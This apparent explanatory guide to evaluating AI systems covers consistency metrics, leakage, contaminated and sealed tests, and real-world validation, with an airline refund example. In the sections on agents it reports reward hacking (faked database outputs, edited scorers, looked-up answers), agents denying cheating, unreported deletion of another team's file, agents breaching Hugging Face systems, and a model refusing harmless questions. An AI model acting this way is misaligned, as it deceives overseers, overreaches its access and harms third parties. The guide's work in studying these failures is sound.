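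Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right in four attempts each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model gets a question wrong in just one of its six runs, the chance that four randomly chosen runs of that question are all correct falls from 100% to C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

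The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%. Differences between models were also larger on family pass^4. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4, although 4.4 points of its shortfall came from refusing to answer harmless questions.

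The lower scores are only partly due to random variation. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was right 95.6% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly and independently over all the questions, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row 49% of the time. The actual figure was 80.5%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs. In these cases, the model consistently failed one version of a problem and solved another. In one problem family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version.

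More reasoning helped with some of these errors. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on questions about images. Mistakes in reading images caused about 73% of all wrong answers.

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong while they were writing the test. They also kept only families whose original question at least three of four people had answered correctly. Even with that filter, people were right on 90.8% of attempts at those original questions, a lower rate than the best models achieved on the whole test. Each person answered a question only once, so the study can't show whether people would be more consistent than the models over 16 attempts.

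## Leaked answers, reused tests and exploited scoring

A margin of error allows for luck in the choice of tasks and variation between runs, but not for a system that has already seen the answers, and repeating the trials won't expose one. A test score predicts how the airline's systems will handle new refund requests only if the test is independent of the system. A classifier's test usually loses that independence when an engineer accidentally lets test emails influence the training. A language model's training text may include the test questions. An agent can look for the answers or interfere with the scoring during the test.

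### Leakage between training and test data

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the right answer that comes from how people collected, sampled or processed the data. New data won't contain that relationship, so the test score is usually too high.

They describe eight types. Four come from poor separation of training and test data: having no test set at all, processing the two sets together, using both to choose the model's inputs, and leaving duplicates in the data. Suppose the airline's engineer has few refund requests, so she copies each one to give the classifier more to learn from. She then splits the emails at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. About 80% of the refund requests in her test set have a copy in the training set, so the classifier's recall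 on them is weak evidence of its recall on new emails. She should have split the emails first and copied only the refund requests in the training set.

Another type of leak is an input that the model shouldn't have. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient was taking drugs for it. The airline would make the same mistake if its classifier could read a case number that starts with "R" because an employee had already sorted the email.

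In the other three types, the test data differ from the data the claim is about. The classifier may have been trained on emails sent after the test emails, which would be impossible in real use. The same people may appear in both the training and test sets, as in a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but tested on patients from the training set. The sample may also be skewed. One study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

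Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 20 reviews from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security. All 20 reported leakage, in a total of 329 papers. The journal version of their study, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), gives 294, and a running list at Princeton University had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals can't be used to estimate what share of scientific papers that use machine learning have leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for fields where somebody had already reported errors. The totals are probably undercounts, since most of the reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

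Kapoor and Narayanan also examined predictions of civil war. Four papers in leading political science journals had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four had leakage. In one, the original researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. In another, the inputs included close stand-ins for civil war itself. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantively better than logistic regression. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, so Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" that argues, for each type of leakage, why their model doesn't have it.

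### Reusing a test set

An engineer can also spoil a clean test set by using it too often. Suppose she tests 100 versions of the classifier on the same 1,000 emails and reports the best score. If every version is truly 94% accurate and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 95.9% by luck alone. Real versions tend to get the same emails wrong, which reduces this effect, but the reported score will still be somewhat too high.

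By 2019, researchers had been competing for almost a decade on the same test images from ImageNet and from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both test sets to check whether this reuse had inflated the scores. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 pictures from the same larger collection as the originals. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new images from the photo site Flickr, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They also followed the original labelling instructions.

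Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best classifier went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split such a drop into three parts:

old accuracy − new accuracy = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + random error

The adaptivity gap is the accuracy a classifier gains because researchers have tuned it to the old test images. The distribution gap comes from systematic differences between the old images and the new ones. With 10,000 images, random error is only about 1 point, so it can't explain the drop in accuracy.

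Recht and colleagues compared many classifiers, because one classifier's scores can't be used to tell which of the two gaps caused the drop. Newer classifiers came after more years of tuning on the same images, so if tuning explained the drop, they should have lost the most accuracy. But the ranking hardly changed, and the better classifiers lost slightly less. On ImageNet, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a 10-point lead on the old images became an 11-point lead on the new ones. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracies were almost exactly the same as on the original test. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers couldn't handle even this small change.

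If reuse raised every classifier's score equally, the comparison wouldn't show it, but it also wouldn't affect which classifier is better. The result is less reassuring for the airline, because ImageNet has 50,000 test images and the airline's test has only 1,000 emails. Chance affects scores more on a smaller test, so an engineer who keeps reusing those emails is much more likely to choose a classifier that scored well by luck.

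### Test questions in a model's training text

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where test makers often publish their questions and answers. People also copy the questions into papers, forums and code collections. A developer can delete exact copies before training but may miss translations and paraphrases. If the airline posted its 200 sample disputes with model replies on its website, next year's model might score well on them only because it had trained on that page.

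Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions in the same style and comparing scores. The ImageNet replication suggests that a ten-point drop may only mean the new questions are harder. Testing several models helps distinguish between these explanations. If one model drops ten points and the others drop two, contamination becomes a much more likely explanation for that model's drop.

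A memorisation probe, like the one OpenAI ran on SWE-bench Verified, directly checks whether a model has seen the test material. Finding no memorisation is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the page it came from.

Testers can also split the questions by date. Suppose the airline has one set of questions published in 2025 and another from 2026. Model A's training text ends in December 2025 and Model B's ends in December 2024:

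| | 2025 questions | 2026 questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Model B | 66% | 62% | 4 points |

Model B can't have been trained on either set, so its 4-point drop suggests that the 2026 questions are harder. That leaves 6 points of Model A's drop for contamination to explain. The effect of contamination may be smaller still, because if some airline rules changed in 2025, Model A could have learned the new rules from news reports rather than from the test questions.

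GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks on SWE-bench Verified. If it solved all of them from memory, that added about six points to its score. Memory may also have helped it on other tasks.

### Sealed tests

Testers can avoid much of this by never publishing the questions. In July 2026, NIST launched a voluntary programme that works this way, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE; NIST, 2026). Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST runs on the hidden data. NIST then publishes each model's scores with a measure of their uncertainty.

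The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to accept only a very limited number of further tests and models in the first of four phases. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in videos. NIST also warns there that a model's results on these tasks may not carry over to new ones.

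Sealing a test keeps it out of training data, but a company could still submit many versions of a model and release the one that happened to score highest. Secrecy also makes a test harder to check, because only the people who run it can find its mistakes. Amazon's team could correct τ-bench's answer keys because the keys were public.

If NIST sent its test questions to a company's servers, the company could record them, and if the company gave NIST its model instead, it would have to trust NIST to keep the model secure. A double-blind design keeps the model from the tester and the questions from the developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to test proprietary models this way.

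### Agents that find a way around the task

An agent can investigate a test while taking it, so keeping the questions out of its training data isn't enough. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ion Stoica. A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster, and the new version passed its tests but no longer stored data. The agent had found that the test values followed a predictable pattern, so it made the program calculate the expected answer whenever a test requested a value.

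This is reward hacking. It was possible because nobody had written down that a database must store whatever its users put in, and because the test used values that a program could work out without storing them. The airline's test could also use predictable values. If every valid request in it is for 240 euros, an agent can pay that amount each time without opening the booking.

Agents also search for published answers. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks in which the agent has to find a hidden piece of text. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of runs passed without cheating. Agents that cheated looked up solutions online or read the hidden text from the test system's files. Some models' pass rates were up to five times higher when runs with cheating were counted.

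Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Part of the difference arises because the 37.1% figure is a share of successful runs only. The same cheating amounts to about 15% of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. Differences in the models or their internet access may explain some of the rest.

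A test set that the agent can't access removes many of these opportunities. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot, the agents received everything the original researchers had released, and they gamed the evaluation in five of 12 tasks. They reported results for only the favourable part of a test set, used test data to choose settings, edited the scoring program or typed in the final outputs.

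For the full study, Zhong and colleagues gave the agents only training and validation data. A separate agent ran the finished models on a hidden test set, and a third read the transcripts for signs of cheating and flagged no runs. The auditing agents had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, so this result is some evidence that the agents didn't cheat. But the researchers had also repaired the tasks, giving them clear metrics and fixed data splits, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from hiding the test set.

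### Cheating rates in December 2026

The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, gives each model's average over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
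| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the best few models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5's true cheating rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best few models and the bottom two is too large to be due to chance. An average of 4% could come from an agent cheating every time in one scenario or occasionally in all 25.

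Gray Swan counts more than score tampering as cheating. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The rates therefore don't measure how far cheating raised these models' scores on other benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

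### Models that recognise a test

A low cheating rate is less reassuring if the model could tell that it was being tested. The airline's copy of the booking system might contain a passenger named Test Passenger and a flight number that no airline uses. An agent that notices this might check identities more carefully than it would with real customers, or it might focus on working out how it is scored.

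Much of the evidence comes from the reasoning that models write before they act. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of the dangers of advanced AI, describes reports of "metagaming", meaning explicit reasoning about how a test or scorer works. It cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale. This figure covers only episodes in which a model cheated, so it doesn't measure how often models recognise a test in general.

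Researchers interpret such evidence differently. MIRI stresses that agents reason openly about fooling the scorer and sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it. Thaman's own, milder interpretation is that models often present an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Zhong and colleagues likewise say that gaming an evaluation needn't involve malicious intent, because research code often lacks a clear metric or a fixed test set.

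Honest confusion probably explains some cases of cheating, but it explains others less well. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A false denial doesn't prove that the model knew it was cheating at the time, since models also give wrong accounts of harmless things they have done. But it does mean that testers can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

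Kouremetis's study tested the confusion theory more directly by repeating every task with clearer rules. One prompt instructed the agents to solve the challenge legitimately and not to search for the solution. A harsher one listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no such instruction to 8.5% with the harshest. Many of the models could therefore refrain from cheating when given explicit rules. Yet eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the harshest prompt, and cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system. Four models seemed to cheat more after a warning, but some of those increases may be due to chance, because each model had only 23 runs per prompt.

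The rate may have dropped to 8.5% because the harsh prompt clarified the rules, or because it also told the agents that somebody would be checking. If the warning contributed, 8.5% may understate how often agents cheat without one.

A controlled comparison gives better evidence of how much test awareness affects behaviour than counting remarks such as "this looks like a test". A model may write the remark and then behave as it would have anyway, or detect a test without writing anything. The airline could run the same refund tasks twice, once with obviously fake names and flight numbers and once with realistic ones. If the agent skips the identity check in 1% of the obvious tests and 6% of the realistic ones, the clues are affecting its behaviour. If the rates are equal, either test awareness doesn't change the agent's behaviour or the agent may have detected both versions as tests.

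### Trials that affect one another and people outside the test

The usual formulas for a margin of error treat trials as independent unless the tester groups them. That assumption may fail when agents can see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

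In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The effect carried over to a different problem with no submissions to look at, where 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent that keeps its memory between tasks could therefore get a different score if the tester changed the order of the tasks.

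If *n* trials fall into groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent trials. Suppose the airline runs 200 refund trials in groups of 20 that share a notes file, and the correlation is 0.4. The 200 trials are then worth about 23, and the margin of error on a 70% success rate grows from about 6 points to about 19.

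Vaid let the agents share their work, but agents may also share work when testers intend to keep them apart. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models that should have been working separately in an internal security evaluation shared information and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in search of answers. Even when trials are planned to be independent, testers have to check the transcripts and shared systems for contact between agents and count any connected trials as one group.

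Testing an agent can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. A classifier returns labels and a drafting model returns text that somebody would have to send, but an agent takes actions, which reach real systems if the test environment has a gap. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports on a UK evaluation in which agents based on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions online.

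The airline should therefore test its refund agent with a payment tool that can't move real money and a mailbox that can't reach real passengers. Lorica points out that telling an agent to stay away from a sensitive system protects it less than removing the agent's credentials or blocking its network access.

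## Whether test scores predict performance in use

External validation checks a system's score against its results in the setting where people use it. A held-out test is internal, because the test emails come from the same source as the training emails and have the same kind of labels. NIST's generalized accuracy covers all questions similar to those in a test, but real requests may not be similar. Testing on a sealed copy of the booking system protects passengers, but the test may not include what real passengers do, such as sending screenshots, writing twice about the same flight and leaving out their booking numbers.

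Suppose the airline's classifier found 80% of refund requests in its held-out test. In its first month of use, it receives 100,000 emails and flags 12,000. An employee reads a random sample from each group and finds that 60% of the flagged emails and 3% of the unflagged ones are refund requests. The classifier therefore found about 7,200 requests and missed about 2,640, so its recall in use is about 73%.

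For the language model and the agent, the airline also has to measure something the test didn't measure. Passengers receive the letters that employees send, which may differ from the model's drafts. An agent that settles refunds correctly may still save no time if employees have to check every refund.

### A sepsis alarm in a Michigan hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, a maker of patient-record software, released a classifier that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the classifier.

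Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues tested the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and published the results in 2021. They compared its scores with the records of 27,697 patients over about ten months. According to NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, these patients had 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports an AUC of only 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays.

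The model raised alerts in about 6,900 stays, and 843 of those involved sepsis, a precision of about 12%. Staff who followed up every alert would have examined about eight patients for each one with sepsis, and the model would still have missed two-thirds of the cases.

Much of the difference between the two AUCs probably comes from the labels. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria from US health agencies. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong, but that billing codes are an imprecise definition of sepsis and not one that matters to patients. The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was also a problem. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order may come too late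 to help.

The Michigan result didn't hold everywhere either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, as good as Epic's best figure. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later comparison of several hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and patients with several illnesses were more common. A hospital therefore can't rely on validation by the developer or by another hospital.

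### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. As *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains, it uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and is trained on each hospital's own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The old version kept running in the background, so they could compare both on the same patients.

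The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide to the model's ranking ability. They were much less useful for predicting how staff would experience the alerts:

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold that finds 60% of cases | Precision at that threshold |
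|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but its alerts are more often false than Oregon's because sepsis is rarer among its patients. The thresholds differ so much that one hospital can't copy another's. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would find fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

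Even the 60% overstates the share of sepsis cases the model finds, because Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. The model can't give a reliable score in that hour without the count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so finding 60% of the remaining cases means finding about 42% of the total.

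The alerts also look less precise when judged by whether the patient develops sepsis soon. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but didn't solve the problem of false alarms.

A model already in use can also affect the labels used to judge it. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. The alert would then look correct whether or not the patient had sepsis. The effect probably wasn't large, since recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals switched models. But the study wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts saved lives, so it doesn't show whether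 the better AUC helps patients.

### People using medical chatbots

A language model's accuracy when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people perform when using it. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a 2025 study led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations. They had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

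On average, models given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models did no better than the control group, naming a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and choosing the right action in less than 44.2%.

Much of the accuracy was lost in the conversations between people and the model. Some people left out important symptoms, and some didn't adopt the model's correct suggestions. A person with a headache may not mention a stiff neck because she doesn't know that it matters. If the model then lists three possible conditions, she has to choose among them without the medical knowledge to do so.

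The researchers also replaced the people with language models playing patients, but the results did not predict how real people would do. A simulated patient is likely to report symptoms more completely than a worried person does, and its medical knowledge helps it recognise a good answer. If the airline tests its refund agent with simulated passengers, it should compare their messages with those of real passengers and check whether the agent fails on the same kinds of request with both.

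The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms that users leave out. Participants worked from written descriptions, and people may describe their own pain differently. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain for today's chatbots, but the study shows that users may not get the right answer from a model that can produce it.

The airline's drafting model could also score well without improving the letters. If 95% of its drafts are correct and employees notice half of the mistakes, 2.5% of the letters they send are wrong. If employees who write every letter themselves get only 2% wrong, the tool saves time but leads employees to send more passengers a wrong deadline. To compare the error rates, the airline would have to assign emails at random to employees with and without the tool and check the letters they send.

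### How benchmark makers support their claims

Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 language-model benchmarks, published in November 2025. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. This was a common problem for abilities such as "harmlessness". Without an agreed definition, it is hard to say which results in real use a score ought to predict.

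Most of the benchmarks came with little evidence about performance outside the test. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review gives AIME, a mathematics exam, as an example of how this can mislead. Students take the exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A language model's score wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. The review leaves out tests that companies published without peer review, which may be better or worse than the ones it covers.

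### Patches that pass tests and patches that maintainers accept

A patch, or proposed change to the code, can pass every test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover. METR (2026) compared test results on SWE-bench Verified with the judgment of maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, covering 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

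The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%.

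After this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor code quality, some broke other parts of the project, and some didn't properly fix the reported fault. The reasons differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models.

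The adjustment is only as accurate as the 68% figure. Reviewers may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If that made them more lenient, the true human rate is below 68%, the models' adjusted scores are higher and the gap is smaller than 24 points. The unadjusted gap is about 35 points, so the tests overstated the models' success with or without the adjustment.

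METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. OpenAI's audit casts doubt on this because it found many tests that reject correct work. METR checked a sample of failed patches covering 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small, so the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, but METR's results were similar after it corrected for the rate it had found.

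We can't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, because each had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. METR thinks better prompts and feedback could fix many of the problems. The airline's refund agent could likewise do much better when an employee can send a case back with a comment, and an end-state test with one attempt wouldn't measure that improvement.

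### Developers working with and without AI

An AI that writes acceptable patches may still not save programmers time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks. The developers chose real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. The developers described the tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look faster by splitting the work assigned to it into smaller tasks.

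The developers expected AI to reduce the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% longer. Economists and machine-learning experts had also predicted large savings. Leading models could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at the time, but neither these scores nor the developers' own impressions predicted the slowdown.

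Becker and colleagues looked for evidence on 21 possible explanations and found support for five. Some of these were specific to the setting, in which developers worked on large, mature projects with high standards and already knew the code well. Someone new to a project might have gained more from the same tools.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones. The plausible ranges run from 38% less to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so either result could be due to chance. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers found AI so useful that they no longer wanted to work without it.

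Some developers refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

If developers withhold tasks from a trial, it can miss a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has two tasks, one that takes ten hours by hand and five with AI, and one that takes two hours either way. AI would reduce the total from twelve hours to seven. If the developer withholds the longer task for fear of having to do it by hand, the trial measures no saving. METR therefore believes that its estimates are probably lower than the true speed-up, but it can't tell by how much.

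Surveys avoid the problem of recruiting people to work without AI, but they depend on people's impressions. METR (2026) reported that the people it surveyed estimated they worked three times as fast with AI, at the median, and that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have been thinking of the first trial, in which developers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

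METR took another approach in a pilot from November 2026, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had the same task, making a model-training program run faster, and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back a task. However, the pilot compares two models on a single task, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI or on other work.

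Faster coding may also increase a company's output by less than expected. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing early adopters with firms that had not yet adopted the tools. Both AI assistants and agents made coding more productive, but only part of the gain reached the firms' software output. With agents, reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. This fits the finding that many patches pass tests but not a maintainer's review. At the airline, an agent could halve the time to prepare a refund without shortening passengers' wait for an employee to approve it.

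### Freelance projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) brings the test closer to real use by giving AI agents 240 freelance projects, most of which came from freelancers who had done the work for clients. The projects include architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web games. They took people 28.9 hours on average and cost a median of $200. The agent receives the same instructions and files as the freelancer did, and three judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects where at least two judges consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

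The researchers first tried detailed rubrics, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they asked for an overall judgement instead. In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI work and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. One typical failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

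The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they were reliable because nearly all the work was unacceptable. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of it would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and becomes harder to judge. They also checked all the work marked as successful, which is a more useful safeguard when successes are this rare.

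Scores have risen quickly since then. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports a rate of 16.1% in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for that model at high effort, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With about 240 projects, the margin of error on 41.3% is about 6 points, so Claude Fable 5.2's lead is too large to be luck. Scaffolds may account for part of the rise since 2025, when changing GPT-5's scaffold raised its score from 0.8% to 1.7%.

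An automation rate of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of freelance work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as work that a paying client would accept, but the judges are not paying clients. The index's 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 kinds of work listed on the freelance site Upwork, and exclude projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting to see results. Agents may do worse on the excluded work, where they would have to ask what the client wants. But they may do better in practice than in the test, because a client can ask for corrections.

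The index is therefore still a benchmark, though a more realistic one than SWE-bench. Validating it externally would require giving agents new paid projects and recording whether clients accept the work, how many corrections they request and what the finished work costs.

### Models that change faster than the studies

Each of these studies covers a limited setting, such as four health systems, a set of written medical scenarios or three software projects. The 19% slowdown applies to experienced developers working in early 2025 on code they knew well, so it is not a general estimate of AI's effect on productivity.

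The studies also go out of date quickly. The newest model in METR's comparison of patches was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 2.1% on the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost twenty times as high 13 months later. Maintainers might accept far more of its patches, or its patches might pass more tests while the gap between passing tests and being accepted stays the same. Finding out would require a new set of reviews. The sepsis model changed more slowly, but the four-system study was still published more than three years after the second version's release.

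The airline can run a smaller study much faster. It could first let the refund agent propose refunds while employees settle every request as before, and compare the agent's proposals with the employees' decisions. Then it could assign 2,000 new requests at random, half to the agent with an employee's approval and half to employees alone. It should assign each request before anyone reads the email, so that nobody can keep difficult cases away from the agent. The airline would measure how many refunds are correct, how much time employees spend and how many passengers have to write again.

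If about 90% of refunds are correct in both groups, the difference between the two rates would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. With 300 refund requests a day, the airline would have the 2,000 requests in a week.

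## Which failures each kind of test catches and misses

A live trial would show the airline how often refunds go wrong, but some mistakes would affect real passengers. Tests before release can catch many failures sooner, and which ones depends on what the scorer examines.

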